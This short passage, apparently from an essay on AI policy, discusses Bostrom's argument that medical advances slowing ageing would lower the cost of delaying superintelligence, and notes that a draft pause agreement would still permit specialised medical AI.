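Better medicine would make waiting less harmful for everyone. Bostrom gives an example in which doctors expect to slow age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years. Waiting 50 years for superintelligence would then carry a smaller risk of death than waiting ten years does now. The draft agreement would still allow specialised AI for medicine, so people could pursue such treatments during a pause.
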